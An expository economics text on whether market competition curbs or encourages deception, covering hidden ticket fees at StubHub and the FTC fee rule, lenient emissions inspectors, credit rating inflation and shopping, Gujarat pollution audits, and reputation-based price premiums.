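Whether firms reveal hidden charges also depends on when they make that decision. In the models above, they make it at the same time as they set prices. In Dahremöller's *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage* (2013), they make it before setting prices. The paper finds that if some firms earn more from extras than others, one of them then has a reason to reveal the charges. At least one firm does so in almost every version of the model, as long as revealing them is free.

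A bank that earns a lot from hidden fees, for example, can afford to offer very cheap accounts. A competitor that earns little from such fees can tell customers about them before either bank sets its prices. The first bank then has less to gain from each new customer, so it has less reason to keep its accounts cheap. In this model, the competitor profits from exposing the fees because price competition weakens, so customers may end up better informed but pay more for the basic account.

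Dahremöller offers Barclays as a possible example. The bank earned little from actively managed funds, and when it launched its iShares index funds, it also advertised the drawbacks of active ones. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the prediction that exposure is most likely where firms differ most in what they earn from hidden charges. It also suggests that a regulator hoping for a whistleblower should look for a firm that would lose little from exposing the charges, even if that firm is not especially honest.

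### When easier shopping drives out honest firms

*Deception and Competition in Search Markets* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2018) shows that making shopping easier, as comparison websites and standard price formats do, can hurt honest firms, although people usually expect it to help them. In the model, each firm sells either a good product or an inferior one that is cheaper to make. Sophisticated customers go from shop to shop until they find a good product that suits them, and each visit takes time or money. Naive customers can see prices but cannot judge quality, and they buy at the first shop they come to.

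An honest firm therefore sells to many customers at a small margin, while a deceptive firm sells only to naive customers at a large margin. When shops become easier to visit, sophisticated customers compare more of them, and honest firms have to cut their margins. Deceptive firms also lower their prices, but their margin never falls below what they save by making the inferior product.

Suppose that a fifth of customers are naive, the inferior product costs 10 less to make, and the value of a good fit varies evenly over a range of 10. If a visit costs 0.10, about 76 percent of firms in the model are honest. They earn 1.93 on each sale, and deceptive firms earn 12.06. If the cost of a visit falls to 0.01, the honest margin drops by more than half, to 0.84, while the deceptive margin drops only to 10.87. Some honest firms then find it more profitable to deceive, and only about 33 percent remain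 honest. The share of honest firms approaches zero as the cost of a visit does.

This harms naive customers if the inferior product is bad enough. Sophisticated customers still gain from easier shopping, though less than if they didn't have to spend time ruling out deceptive shops. Gamp and Krähmer kept the main result in the version they published in 2022, but it is certain only when visiting a shop takes very little effort. When visits take more effort, the effect depends on how customers' tastes vary, and the paper gives an example in which easier shopping increases the share of honest firms.

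In this model, by contrast, good products are profitable, so an honest firm that could educate the entire market would do so and take customers from the deceptive firms. But a firm that can educate only its own visitors has no reason to. A naive visitor would buy anyway, while an educated one might leave to look for a product that suits her better. Whether honest firms expose deception may therefore depend on whether they can reach their rivals' customers.

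### Customers who choose how much to think

All these models fix the number of naive customers in advance, or change it only when customers learn from a firm or from experience. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, Balzer and Young (2026) let customers choose whether to make the effort to become sophisticated. Naive customers in their model mispredict their own future behaviour, such as how soon they will repay a loan. The more a naive customer stands to lose, the more customers make the effort. Firms therefore face a trade-off between the depth of exploitation, which is how much worse off each naive customer is than a sophisticated one, and its reach, which is the share of customers who stay naive.

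A monopolist has to take both into account. If a loss of depth $x$ leads a share $F(x)$ of customers to become sophisticated, it chooses $x$ to maximise

$$[1 - F(x)]\,[x - L(x)],$$

where $L(x)$ is the value lost by steering naive customers towards the wrong choices. Going deeper can earn more from each naive customer but leaves fewer of them, so the monopolist holds back. Competing firms don't. Each has to make its offer as attractive as possible to naive customers, and if it offers a less harmful contract that looks less generous, they go to a rival.

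Here is an invented case in which customers are worse off as a result. An online casino's games are worth nothing to its customers in the long run. The games cost 10 to provide, but in a moment of temptation customers would pay up to 20. Four fifths of customers could see through the casino's offers with effort that is as bad for them as losing 5. For the rest, the effort would be worse than losing 20. A monopolist keeps each customer's loss just under 5, so nobody makes the effort. Competing casinos offer a joining bonus of 10, which naive customers expect to pocket without playing. But they do play, and lose 10 overall. Four fifths of customers now make the effort to avoid this, and the others lose 10. Counting the effort as a loss of 5, the average loss is 6, compared with just under 5 under the monopolist.

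Naive customers resemble the fish in Gordon's fishery in that a single owner conserves them while competing firms deplete them. But price competition, not this depletion, eliminates the firms' profits, and it would do so even if every customer stayed naive.

Balzer and Young find that competition always helps customers in their model when the number of naive customers is fixed. When customers can choose whether to be naive, they expect competition to be safer for products that people use too little, such as gyms, than for products that tempt people to overspend, such as gambling. The weakest assumption is that customers, before doing any thinking, correctly judge how much it would save them. Balzer and Young acknowledge the tension and suggest that people may learn this from experience or advice.

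Whenever competition harms customers in this model, it also deepens exploitation, which prompts more customers to become sophisticated. A regulator who noticed that customers were becoming harder to fool might conclude that competition was reducing exploitation, when customers were defending themselves against worse offers.

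## Hidden charges in practice, and rules on showing the full price

The American ticket resale website StubHub used to list only the seller's price for each ticket and add its own fee at the checkout. In January 2014 it began showing the full price from the start, and in August 2015 it ran an experiment comparing the two methods.

### What hidden fees did to ticket buyers

In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed StubHub's experiment, which covered several million people from 19 to 31 August. A randomly chosen half of StubHub's American visitors kept seeing full prices. The other half saw prices without the fee, which was about 15 percent, until they had picked a ticket and reached the checkout. Both groups were offered the same tickets at the same final prices.

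The people who saw the fee late spent almost 21 percent more. They were 14 percent more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought one spent about 5 percent more than buyers in the other group. They were also more likely to buy seats in the first four rows. The 5 percent probably understates how much hiding the fee led people to choose more expensive tickets, because it also drew in extra buyers, who likely chose cheaper tickets and lowered the average.

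Click records help explain the result. About 28 percent of the hidden-fee group selected a ticket, compared with 24 percent of the full-price group. Among people who reached the last step, where the hidden fee appeared, only 19 percent of the hidden-fee group bought, compared with 33 percent of the full-price group. StubHub still sold more tickets to the hidden-fee group because so many more of them reached that step. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper after seeing the fee.

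StubHub's customers learned little from experience, although Gabaix and Laibson expected customers to learn to avoid a fee after paying it often enough. Even those who had visited the site at least ten times spent 15 percent more when it hid the fee. When StubHub began hiding fees from everybody on 1 September, customers whose fees had already been hidden for ten days spent as much as those who were new to hidden fees. Knowing that a fee exists may not help much if the buyer still has to work it out for every ticket on the page. There is also no sign that customers left in anger. Buyers from the hidden-fee group were about 3 percent less likely to abandon StubHub over the following year, though Blake and colleagues warn that buyers also learn from a purchase whether the site is reliable.

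Hidden charges don't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people began to buy a ticket, but more dropped out when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. The result may differ from StubHub's because a filmgoer who has already chosen a film has little to compare, while a StubHub customer may be looking at hundreds of seats.

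Rival sites were also hiding their fees during the StubHub experiment, so some people who left after seeing StubHub's full price may have bought a similar seat elsewhere. The 14 percent may therefore include purchases taken from rivals as well as purchases that would not otherwise have happened. Trading up, however, happened among people who bought from StubHub anyway, so it would give StubHub a reason to hide its fee even if every rival were honest.

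### Showing full prices alone

According to Sports Business Daily (2015), StubHub's customers had routinely named service charges as one of their main annoyances, and its executives expected competitors to show full prices too. Few competitors did. Tone Deaf, a music site, gives the example of seats for an AC/DC concert in Los Angeles, which StubHub listed at $385 and its rival Vivid Seats at $278. Vivid's fees brought its price to about $349, so the gap was about $36 rather than the $107 that the listings showed.

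StubHub lost roughly 20 percent of its share of the resale market while it showed full prices, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate cited by Hypebot. Professional ticket brokers reported that their sales on the site had fallen 15 to 50 percent. Pollstar's *StubHub Ditches All-In Pricing* reported that StubHub went back to hiding its fees by default in September 2015, although users could still choose to see full prices.

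The company's president, Scott Cutler, concluded that customers say they want transparency but don't shop that way. This is unfair to the customers, because someone who clicks on the $278 ticket may want to know the full price and believe she is looking at it.

StubHub's retreat from full prices is close to a race to the bottom, since it gave up a higher standard largely because its rivals kept to a lower one. It is less certain how much business StubHub lost by showing full prices, because nobody can observe how it would have done over the same twenty months with hidden fees. New competitors had also entered the market. Pollstar notes that Ticketmaster was using paperless tickets to keep seats off StubHub, and that StubHub had lost millions when it failed to fill thousands of Super Bowl orders.

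The case also doesn't show that an honest firm can't win customers by exposing its rivals. StubHub put up notices on its own pages saying that its prices included everything, but the customers it needed to reach were on other sites, looking at lower listed prices. And an honest seller whose total price was clearly the lowest might have done better than one that still cost $36 more after fees.

### Complicated offers in the laboratory

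A firm can also make its prices hard to compare by adding so many extras and conditions that customers stop reading, even if it hides no single fee. Fehr and Wu (2021), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, set up laboratory markets in which competing sellers could do this. When the extras only complicated the product, buyers avoided that product, so competition kept sellers from relying on complexity to protect their profits.

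Competition worked badly when the extras were worth having. Buyers then had a reason to consider complicated products, but they looked at fewer offers and examined them less closely, and sellers exploited this by hiding the unattractive parts. Even the best product sold for more than it cost to supply, and buyers often failed to find it. When Fehr and Wu took away the sellers' ability to complicate their products, prices quickly fell to cost.

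A complicated offer can have an innocent explanation. A phone contract, for example, may be complicated because it includes insurance and foreign calls that the buyer wants. Buyers can reject complexity that serves no purpose, so we should expect confusing offers to survive mainly where some of the complexity is useful. A rule on showing the full price has limited effect in such a market, because customers choose different extras and there is no single total to show.

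### Financial advisers with a record

Deceptive firms can also last because they end up with different customers from honest firms, as in the alarm market that split in two. The best evidence comes from financial advisers in the United States. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), used public records covering every adviser registered there from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, such as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement or a penalty from a regulator. At some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. About a third of the offenders had offended more than once, and an adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

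Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. Of those, 44 percent found another job in the industry within a year, so nearly three quarters of all offenders were still advising customers a year later. The firms that hired them paid less and already employed more advisers with records of misconduct. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties where people were older, less educated and richer.

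Egan and his co-authors suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and make their money from unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean record to attract sophisticated ones. Anyone can look up an adviser's record online for free, but many customers evidently don't, so an honest firm has a good reputation only with those who check.

The figures omit unreported misconduct and include some misconduct that is not deception, such as trading without a customer's permission. The county figures show where offenders worked, not whom they cheated. Still, the pattern doesn't look like a race to the bottom, because many firms kept dismissing offenders for a decade even though others were willing to hire them.

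### One rule for every seller

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped enforcing its rules on some deceptive pricing more than 50 years ago, on the theory that competition would keep firms honest, according to Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe in *The Power of Revealing True Prices*. They study false discounts, such as a sofa at $599 with a "regular" price of $1,399 that the shop hardly ever charges. They argue that both competition and false discounts have grown since the FTC stopped enforcing the rules, which counts against the theory, though much else about shopping has also changed. Their experiment with 900 people is stronger evidence. A high regular price made people more likely to buy, but the effect disappeared when the label also showed the price the shop had charged most often.

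The FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, which took effect on 12 May 2025, covers tickets for live events and short-term lodging such as hotel rooms. Wherever a seller shows a price, it must show the total of everything the customer has to pay, with limited exceptions, and make that total more prominent than any other price. The seller also must not misrepresent what a fee is for. Breaking the rule can cost up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. The law firm Hudson Cook reports that a similar rule for rented housing is at an early stage.

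StubHub had asked for such a rule. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) quotes the company as telling the agency that federal action was necessary to bring in full prices "equitably across the industry". An invented example shows why a firm that would lose if it alone showed full prices might want a law that makes every firm show them.

Suppose two sites list the same tickets at $100. One adds a fee of $10 and the other a fee of $15. If both hide their fees, they look equally cheap and sell 50 tickets each. If both show full prices, fewer people buy, but more of those who do choose the site with the lower fee. If only one shows its full price, most buyers go to the other. The sites' earnings from fees might then be:

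| Sites showing full prices | Low-fee site | High-fee site |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 tickets, $500 | 50 tickets, $750 |
| Only the low-fee site | 25 tickets, $250 | 70 tickets, $1,050 |
| Only the high-fee site | 75 tickets, $750 | 20 tickets, $300 |
| Both | 60 tickets, $600 | 30 tickets, $450 |

The low-fee site would halve its earnings if it alone showed full prices, but it gains $100 if a law makes both sites show them. The high-fee site loses $300 under the law, so it has reason to lobby against it. Together the sites earn less under the law, so this is not a commons they would both agree to protect. If their fees were equal and they split the smaller market evenly, both would oppose the law.

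The low-fee site also does best when it breaks the law and its rival obeys it. A firm can therefore sincerely support a rule and still be tempted to break it, as the FTC accused StubHub of doing.

According to the complaint, StubHub planned to start complying only after the rule was in force, and to change National Football League tickets last, because the league was publishing its schedule that week. On 14 May, for example, it listed a Dallas Cowboys ticket at $236 and added a $59 fee at checkout. In an internal review in June, StubHub attributed an initial rise in business to competitors having switched to full prices while it had not. It predicted that it would generally lose sales or market share after complying, because "Lowest lead-in price wins."

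That prediction makes it harder to explain why StubHub supported the rule. It may have expected to gain in the long run once smaller rivals could no longer lure customers with a low first price. It may also have thought that a rule was coming anyway and that supporting it was good publicity. StubHub is less likely to have supported the rule because its own fees were low, judging by the AC/DC tickets, though those were for one concert ten years earlier.

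### Enforcement and effects

According to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC sent StubHub a warning letter on 14 May 2025, and the company fixed the problem by the next day. In April 2026 StubHub agreed to refund $10 million to people who had bought tickets during the three days. The company told Hypebot that it strongly disagreed with the FTC's view and had long supported showing full prices.

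Refunding fees takes away what a seller gained but adds little punishment. A seller that expected to be caught only some of the time, and then only to return the money, would still profit from hiding its fees. However, regulators can easily check ticket prices, and StubHub kept its advantage for only three days.

Some sellers collect much the same money through charges that are optional in name. In July 2026 the travel app Hopper agreed to pay $35 million to settle an FTC case. The FTC alleged that the "total price" Hopper showed customers left out a tip and a charge for priority support, and that Hopper had preselected both on a part of the screen that customers saw only if they scrolled down. The FTC said Hopper's own tests indicated that most people would decline the charges if they saw them clearly and had to opt in. The case rested mainly on the general ban on deception, and the new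 rule covered only lodging booked since May 2025.

Britain bans drip pricing, which means revealing compulsory charges bit by bit during a purchase, in most consumer markets. Since April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has required a seller that advertises a product with a price to include in it every charge the customer cannot avoid. If the seller cannot calculate a charge in advance, it must explain how it will work the charge out. The Competition and Markets Authority opened its first investigations under the new powers in November 2025, into eight firms including two driving schools and the ticket site Viagogo, which belongs to the same company as the American site StubHub.

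The American rule seems to have reduced sales noticeably but not drastically. StubHub estimated that it caused a one-time drop of 10 percent in the North American resale market, according to Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* (2025). In the 2015 experiment, going from hidden fees to full prices would have reduced spending by about 17 percent. We would expect a smaller fall when all sites switch together, because customers cannot leave for a rival that only looks cheaper. But the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and StubHub had just gone public, which gave it a reason to blame weak sales on a temporary cause. The total value of tickets sold on its site still rose by 11 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to StubHub (2025).

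None of this shows whether buyers pay less. Airlines offer some evidence, because since January 2012 the US Department of Transportation has required them to include all compulsory taxes and fees in advertised fares. Sebastien Bradley and Naomi Feldman, in *Hidden Baggage* (2020), compared routes with heavier and lighter taxes before and after the change. They found that once travellers could see the tax in the fare, demand and ticket revenue fell on the heavily taxed routes, and passengers bore a smaller share of the tax, with airlines absorbing more of it.

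## When the paying customer wants a false report

Ticket buyers and airline passengers lose money when a seller deceives them, and once they notice, they can buy from someone else. But a driver who pays for an emissions test gains when the inspector falsely passes a dirty car. The inspector deceives a third party, the state, which relies on the report, and the neighbours breathe the exhaust. A company that pays an agency to rate its bonds, or an auditor to check its pollution, may also prefer a flattering report to an accurate one.

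### How a strict inspector loses business

In an invented example, a garage expects to earn $300 in future repairs from each driver who keeps coming back. Passing a car that pollutes too much costs it an average of $60 in penalties. A garage with no rivals fails the car, because the driver has nowhere else to go.

Now suppose that one garage in ten passes every car. The other garages don't know which of their rivals do this, but drivers find out. If a garage fails a driver's car and a lenient rival is nearby, the driver leaves for good. With $n$ rivals, failing a dirty car costs the garage an average of

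$$300\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

| Rivals nearby | Cost of failing the car if all drivers know who is lenient | Cost if half of them know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $15 |
| 2 | $57 | $29 |
| 3 | $81 | $41 |
| 4 | $103 | $52 |
| 5 | $123 | $61 |

If all drivers know which garages are lenient, the garage stays strict with two rivals and becomes lenient with three. Its neighbours then have a rival that is certain to be lenient, so staying strict costs each of them the full $300, and they become lenient too. This is a true race to the bottom, and better-informed customers make it worse. If only half the drivers know where to go, it takes five rivals to start it. Traceability protected honest bottlers in the olive oil example because customers used it to avoid bad oil, whereas drivers use what they know about garages to find bad inspectors.

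When the deceived person chooses the firm, having more competitors makes it easier to leave one that cheats. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that companies do worse in their product markets after misconduct, but that the effect is significant only if they face competitive pressure. The finding fits this reasoning, though it covers more kinds of misconduct than deception.

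Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by finding a niche. For example, a garage that is the only one nearby to repair vintage cars could fail a vintage car at inspection without losing the owner as a customer.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. Owners whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a station that lost a customer also lost years of repair work.

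Bennett and colleagues could not observe cheating directly, so they measured leniency by the share of cars that passed, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.09 percentage point higher pass rate. Since about 7 percent of cars failed, that is equivalent to about one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The first nearby rival seems to have had about three times the effect of the average one.

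Stations choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues do not regard the result as definitive proof that competition caused the leniency. For example, mechanics in busy areas might learn more from one another. But at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the police or a university, pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations, did not rise either.

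Another check compares cars that were easier and harder to pass fraudulently. A car's computer stores fault codes, which a mechanic can erase just before the test. Erasing them also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to look for faults. The state let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 take the test with two of these indicators unset but allowed newer cars only one, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. The effect of competition appeared in the older cars and was close to zero in the newer ones.

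With each additional nearby rival, pass rates rose about four times as much at new stations as at established ones. The new stations had few regular customers and could not offer a low introductory price, and 40 percent of them closed within a year.

The measured effect is small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, equal to about 2 percent of the number of recorded failures. Earlier studies they cite, mostly of an older type of test, suggest that inspectors fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail. Rivals within two blocks can therefore explain only a little of the cheating. But drivers can easily go further than two blocks, so stations without close neighbours also had competitors, and the comparison misses any leniency those competitors caused.

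### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Bonds rated BBB or better count as investment grade, and the rest are known as junk. Many pension funds and other investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a better rating lets a company borrow more cheaply. The agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. In the early 1970s they switched to charging the companies they rated, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

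For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business, and many officials hoped that more competition would improve the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether it did by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare what Moody's and S&P did under more and less competition.

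The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. When its share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five was rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. After adjusting for lasting differences between firms and changes in their finances, the estimate falls to about one in nine and is only weakly significant. Ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch had a larger share. In one comparison, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

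Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits a good reputation would bring, so the rating agencies compromised a little on quality. They do not think the agencies set out to deceive anyone. They contrast ratings with stock analysts' recommendations, where other researchers found that competition had positive effects. The institutional investors who use those recommendations pay for them indirectly, and they also find out whether the advice was good much sooner than they would with a bond rating, since a bond may take 20 years to mature.

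Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have become higher or less accurate anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where profits or borrowing were rising, and companies' accounts predicted default at least as well where Fitch's market share was high as where it was low. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) nevertheless reopened the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, comparing the view that competition inflates ratings with the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputation by inflating them.

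The evidence from other ratings markets is mixed. According to a study cited by Becker and Milbourn, ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P began to compete with the one established agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so the lower ratings are the opposite of what the garage example would lead us to expect. An agency may sometimes do better by distinguishing itself from a lenient rival than by copying it.

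Investors do not always want accurate ratings either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded.

### Shopping for a rating

A company can also ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the ones it likes. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model this practice in *The Credit Ratings Game*, with structured products particularly in mind, which are investments built out of many loans, such as mortgages. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Large numbers of structured products lost their high ratings from that year onwards.

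In the model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the rest are bad and default with probability $p$. An agency's analysis correctly identifies an investment's type with probability $e$. The issuer, the company selling the investment, sees the proposed rating and pays a fee $\phi$ only if it wants the rating published. Sophisticated investors understand how this arrangement affects the agency's incentives. Trusting investors take a published rating at face value and infer nothing from a missing one.

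An agency that believes an investment is bad can collect the fee only by calling it good. If the investment then defaults, investors discover the lie and the agency loses future profits worth $\rho$. The analysis is right with probability $e$ and a bad investment defaults with probability $p$, so the agency lies when

$$\phi > e\,p\,\rho.$$

Suppose a rating agency's analysis is right 90 percent of the time, a tenth of bad investments default, and the agency has 100 in future profits to lose. Lying costs it 9 on average, so it will not lie for a fee of 6. In a boom, when perhaps a twentieth of bad investments default, lying costs 4.5 and the agency accepts the fee. A boom may also bring in more trusting investors, which raises the fee issuers will pay for a good rating.

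A second agency does not necessarily make lying more tempting. A second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, so competing agencies earn lower fees from inflated ratings than a monopolist would, although they probably also have less future business to lose. The harm in the model comes from shopping, in which the issuer publishes the good ratings and hides the others. This misleads investors even if every agency is honest. If each agency is independently right 80 percent of the time, the chance that a bad investment gets at least one good rating is 20 percent with one agency, 36 percent with two and 49 percent with three. *Rating-Shopping* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) adds that issuers who shop prefer complex assets, because these give them a wider range of ratings to choose from.

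Bolton and colleagues find that one honest agency serves the market better than two honest ones if enough investors are trusting. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. But the model can't explain the results for corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating.

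The same three economists had earlier modelled banks that advise investors on the products they sell them. In that model, competition reduced the banks' incentive to oversell, because they gained by giving investors information that set their products apart. The banks were competing for the same investors who needed honest advice.

One remedy is to make issuers pay before they see the rating, as the three main agencies agreed to do in 2008 under a settlement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. In the model, upfront payment removes an agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide bad ones unless agencies must publish every rating. An agency that has already been paid also has little reason to work carefully, so somebody has to check its methods.

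### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed pollution auditors' pay and checked their work at the same time. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential had had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note that this gave auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

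The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For each of the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more.

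Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to appear compliant but not so low as to raise suspicion.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

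The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report put them at the most risk. The estimate is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the fall. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings that met the legal limit hardly changed.

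Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that each reform needs the others. Random checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody checked the results. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

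3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes part of the study's influence to the pollution board's help in running it from the start. The board's involvement may also limit how far the result applies elsewhere. A regulator that did not want accurate reports would have little reason to pay for them, and if it ignored the reports, plants would have little reason to clean up.

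### Whether credibility is a commons

People who rely on certificates often cannot tell whether the inspector was strict or lenient, so all inspectors share the same credibility, and each false report can reduce it. In Gujarat, the audits had little credibility left. The pollution board considered them so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, and industry went to court to have them abolished, arguing that the board did not act on them.

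But the audit firms that worked under both systems had the same shared credibility in each, and they reported differently depending on who chose and paid them. The loss of credibility followed from the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

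Auditors may not suffer much when people stop believing them. Olive oil bottlers lose sales once customers stop trusting the oil, but the law in Gujarat required plants to buy an audit whether or not anybody believed it. A New York driver gets the same right to drive from a lenient inspection station as from a strict one. Bond investors can refuse to pay more for a highly rated bond, so rating agencies' credibility is a shared resource worth protecting. But rules that require pension funds and insurers to rely on ratings sustain demand for them even after investors stop believing them.

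Publishing each inspector's record would protect honest inspectors if the people relying on the reports could reject those from lenient inspectors. If they must accept every report, publishing the records mainly helps dishonest customers find lenient inspectors.

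## When a firm's own reputation makes honesty pay

In the olive oil example, customers who could trace bad oil to its bottler kept bottlers honest, as long as the bottlers made a profit on honest sales. But competition pushes prices towards cost, so a firm with many rivals may earn too little from honest sales to make even an excellent reputation worth protecting.

### The margin that keeps a firm honest

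Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied a market that relies entirely on reputation. No court enforces contracts, and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. But customers know which firm made what they bought. If a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next time they shop, and none of them ever buys from it again.

Even the prospect of losing future sales doesn't keep firms honest if the price only covers their costs. Suppose a good pair of boots costs 10 to make, and an inferior pair that looks the same costs 6. At a price of 10, an honest firm never makes a profit. A firm that passes off inferior boots as good ones makes 4 a pair, and then loses only sales that would have earned it nothing. Every firm would cheat, so customers who understood this would pay no more than 6. They wouldn't be deceived, but they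 also couldn't buy good boots.

A higher price solves the problem. Suppose customers buy boots once a year at a price $p$, and let $\delta$ be the weight a firm gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. Cheating still saves 4 a pair today. It costs the firm a margin of $p - 10$ next year, the year after that, and so on. Honesty pays if those lost margins are worth at least 4 today:

$$(p-10)(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = (p-10)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 4.$$

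If $\delta$ is 0.9, the future margins are worth nine times one year's margin, so the price must be at least 10.44. If $\delta$ is 0.5, they are worth just one year's margin, so the price must be at least 14. The honesty premium is the difference between this minimum price and the cost of 10.

A firm that happens to have unusually many customers this year has more people to cheat, but not necessarily more future business to lose. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, allows for this in a general formula:

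$$p^* = c_H + \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma}{\bar\sigma}\,(c_H - c_L).$$

Here $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of the good and inferior products, $\hat\sigma$ is the highest market share the firm might have in a year, and $\bar\sigma$ is its average share. Economists call $p^*$ the quality-assuring price. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and a firm's share in its best year is twice its average, the price of boots must be 10.89 instead of 10.44.

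Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay so that firms will keep their promises. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because people trusted them with precious metals.

### How large the premium has to be

The premium depends heavily on how soon a deceived customer's experience affects the firm's sales. Suppose a firm always counts a dollar next year as worth 90 cents today. The price that keeps it honest is then:

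| Time before customers react to cheating | Price needed |
|---|---|
| A week | 10.01 |
| A year | 10.44 |
| Ten years | 17.47 |

Reputation therefore costs less as a safeguard for bread than for roofs. A roofer's customers can shorten the time before dishonesty hurts sales by talking to one another, and a chain can shorten it by using one name for many branches.

Customers may also fail to notice that they were cheated. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980, a working paper published in revised form in 1983) shows that this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If customers have a one-in-four chance of detecting inferior boots each year, the premium must be four times as large, which raises the price from 10.44 to 11.78. With a credence good, the chance of detection may be so small that no realistic premium is enough.

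A firm that may not survive also needs a larger premium. If it has a 20 percent chance of closing each year, it weights next year's profit by 0.72 instead of 0.9, so the price must be 11.56. The same is true of a firm that expects its sales to shrink by a fifth every year. If everybody knows when a firm will close, Klein and Leffler find that no premium can keep it honest. It will cheat in its last year because it has no later sales to lose, so customers will pay only 6 that year. The year before, it therefore has no future profit to protect and will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

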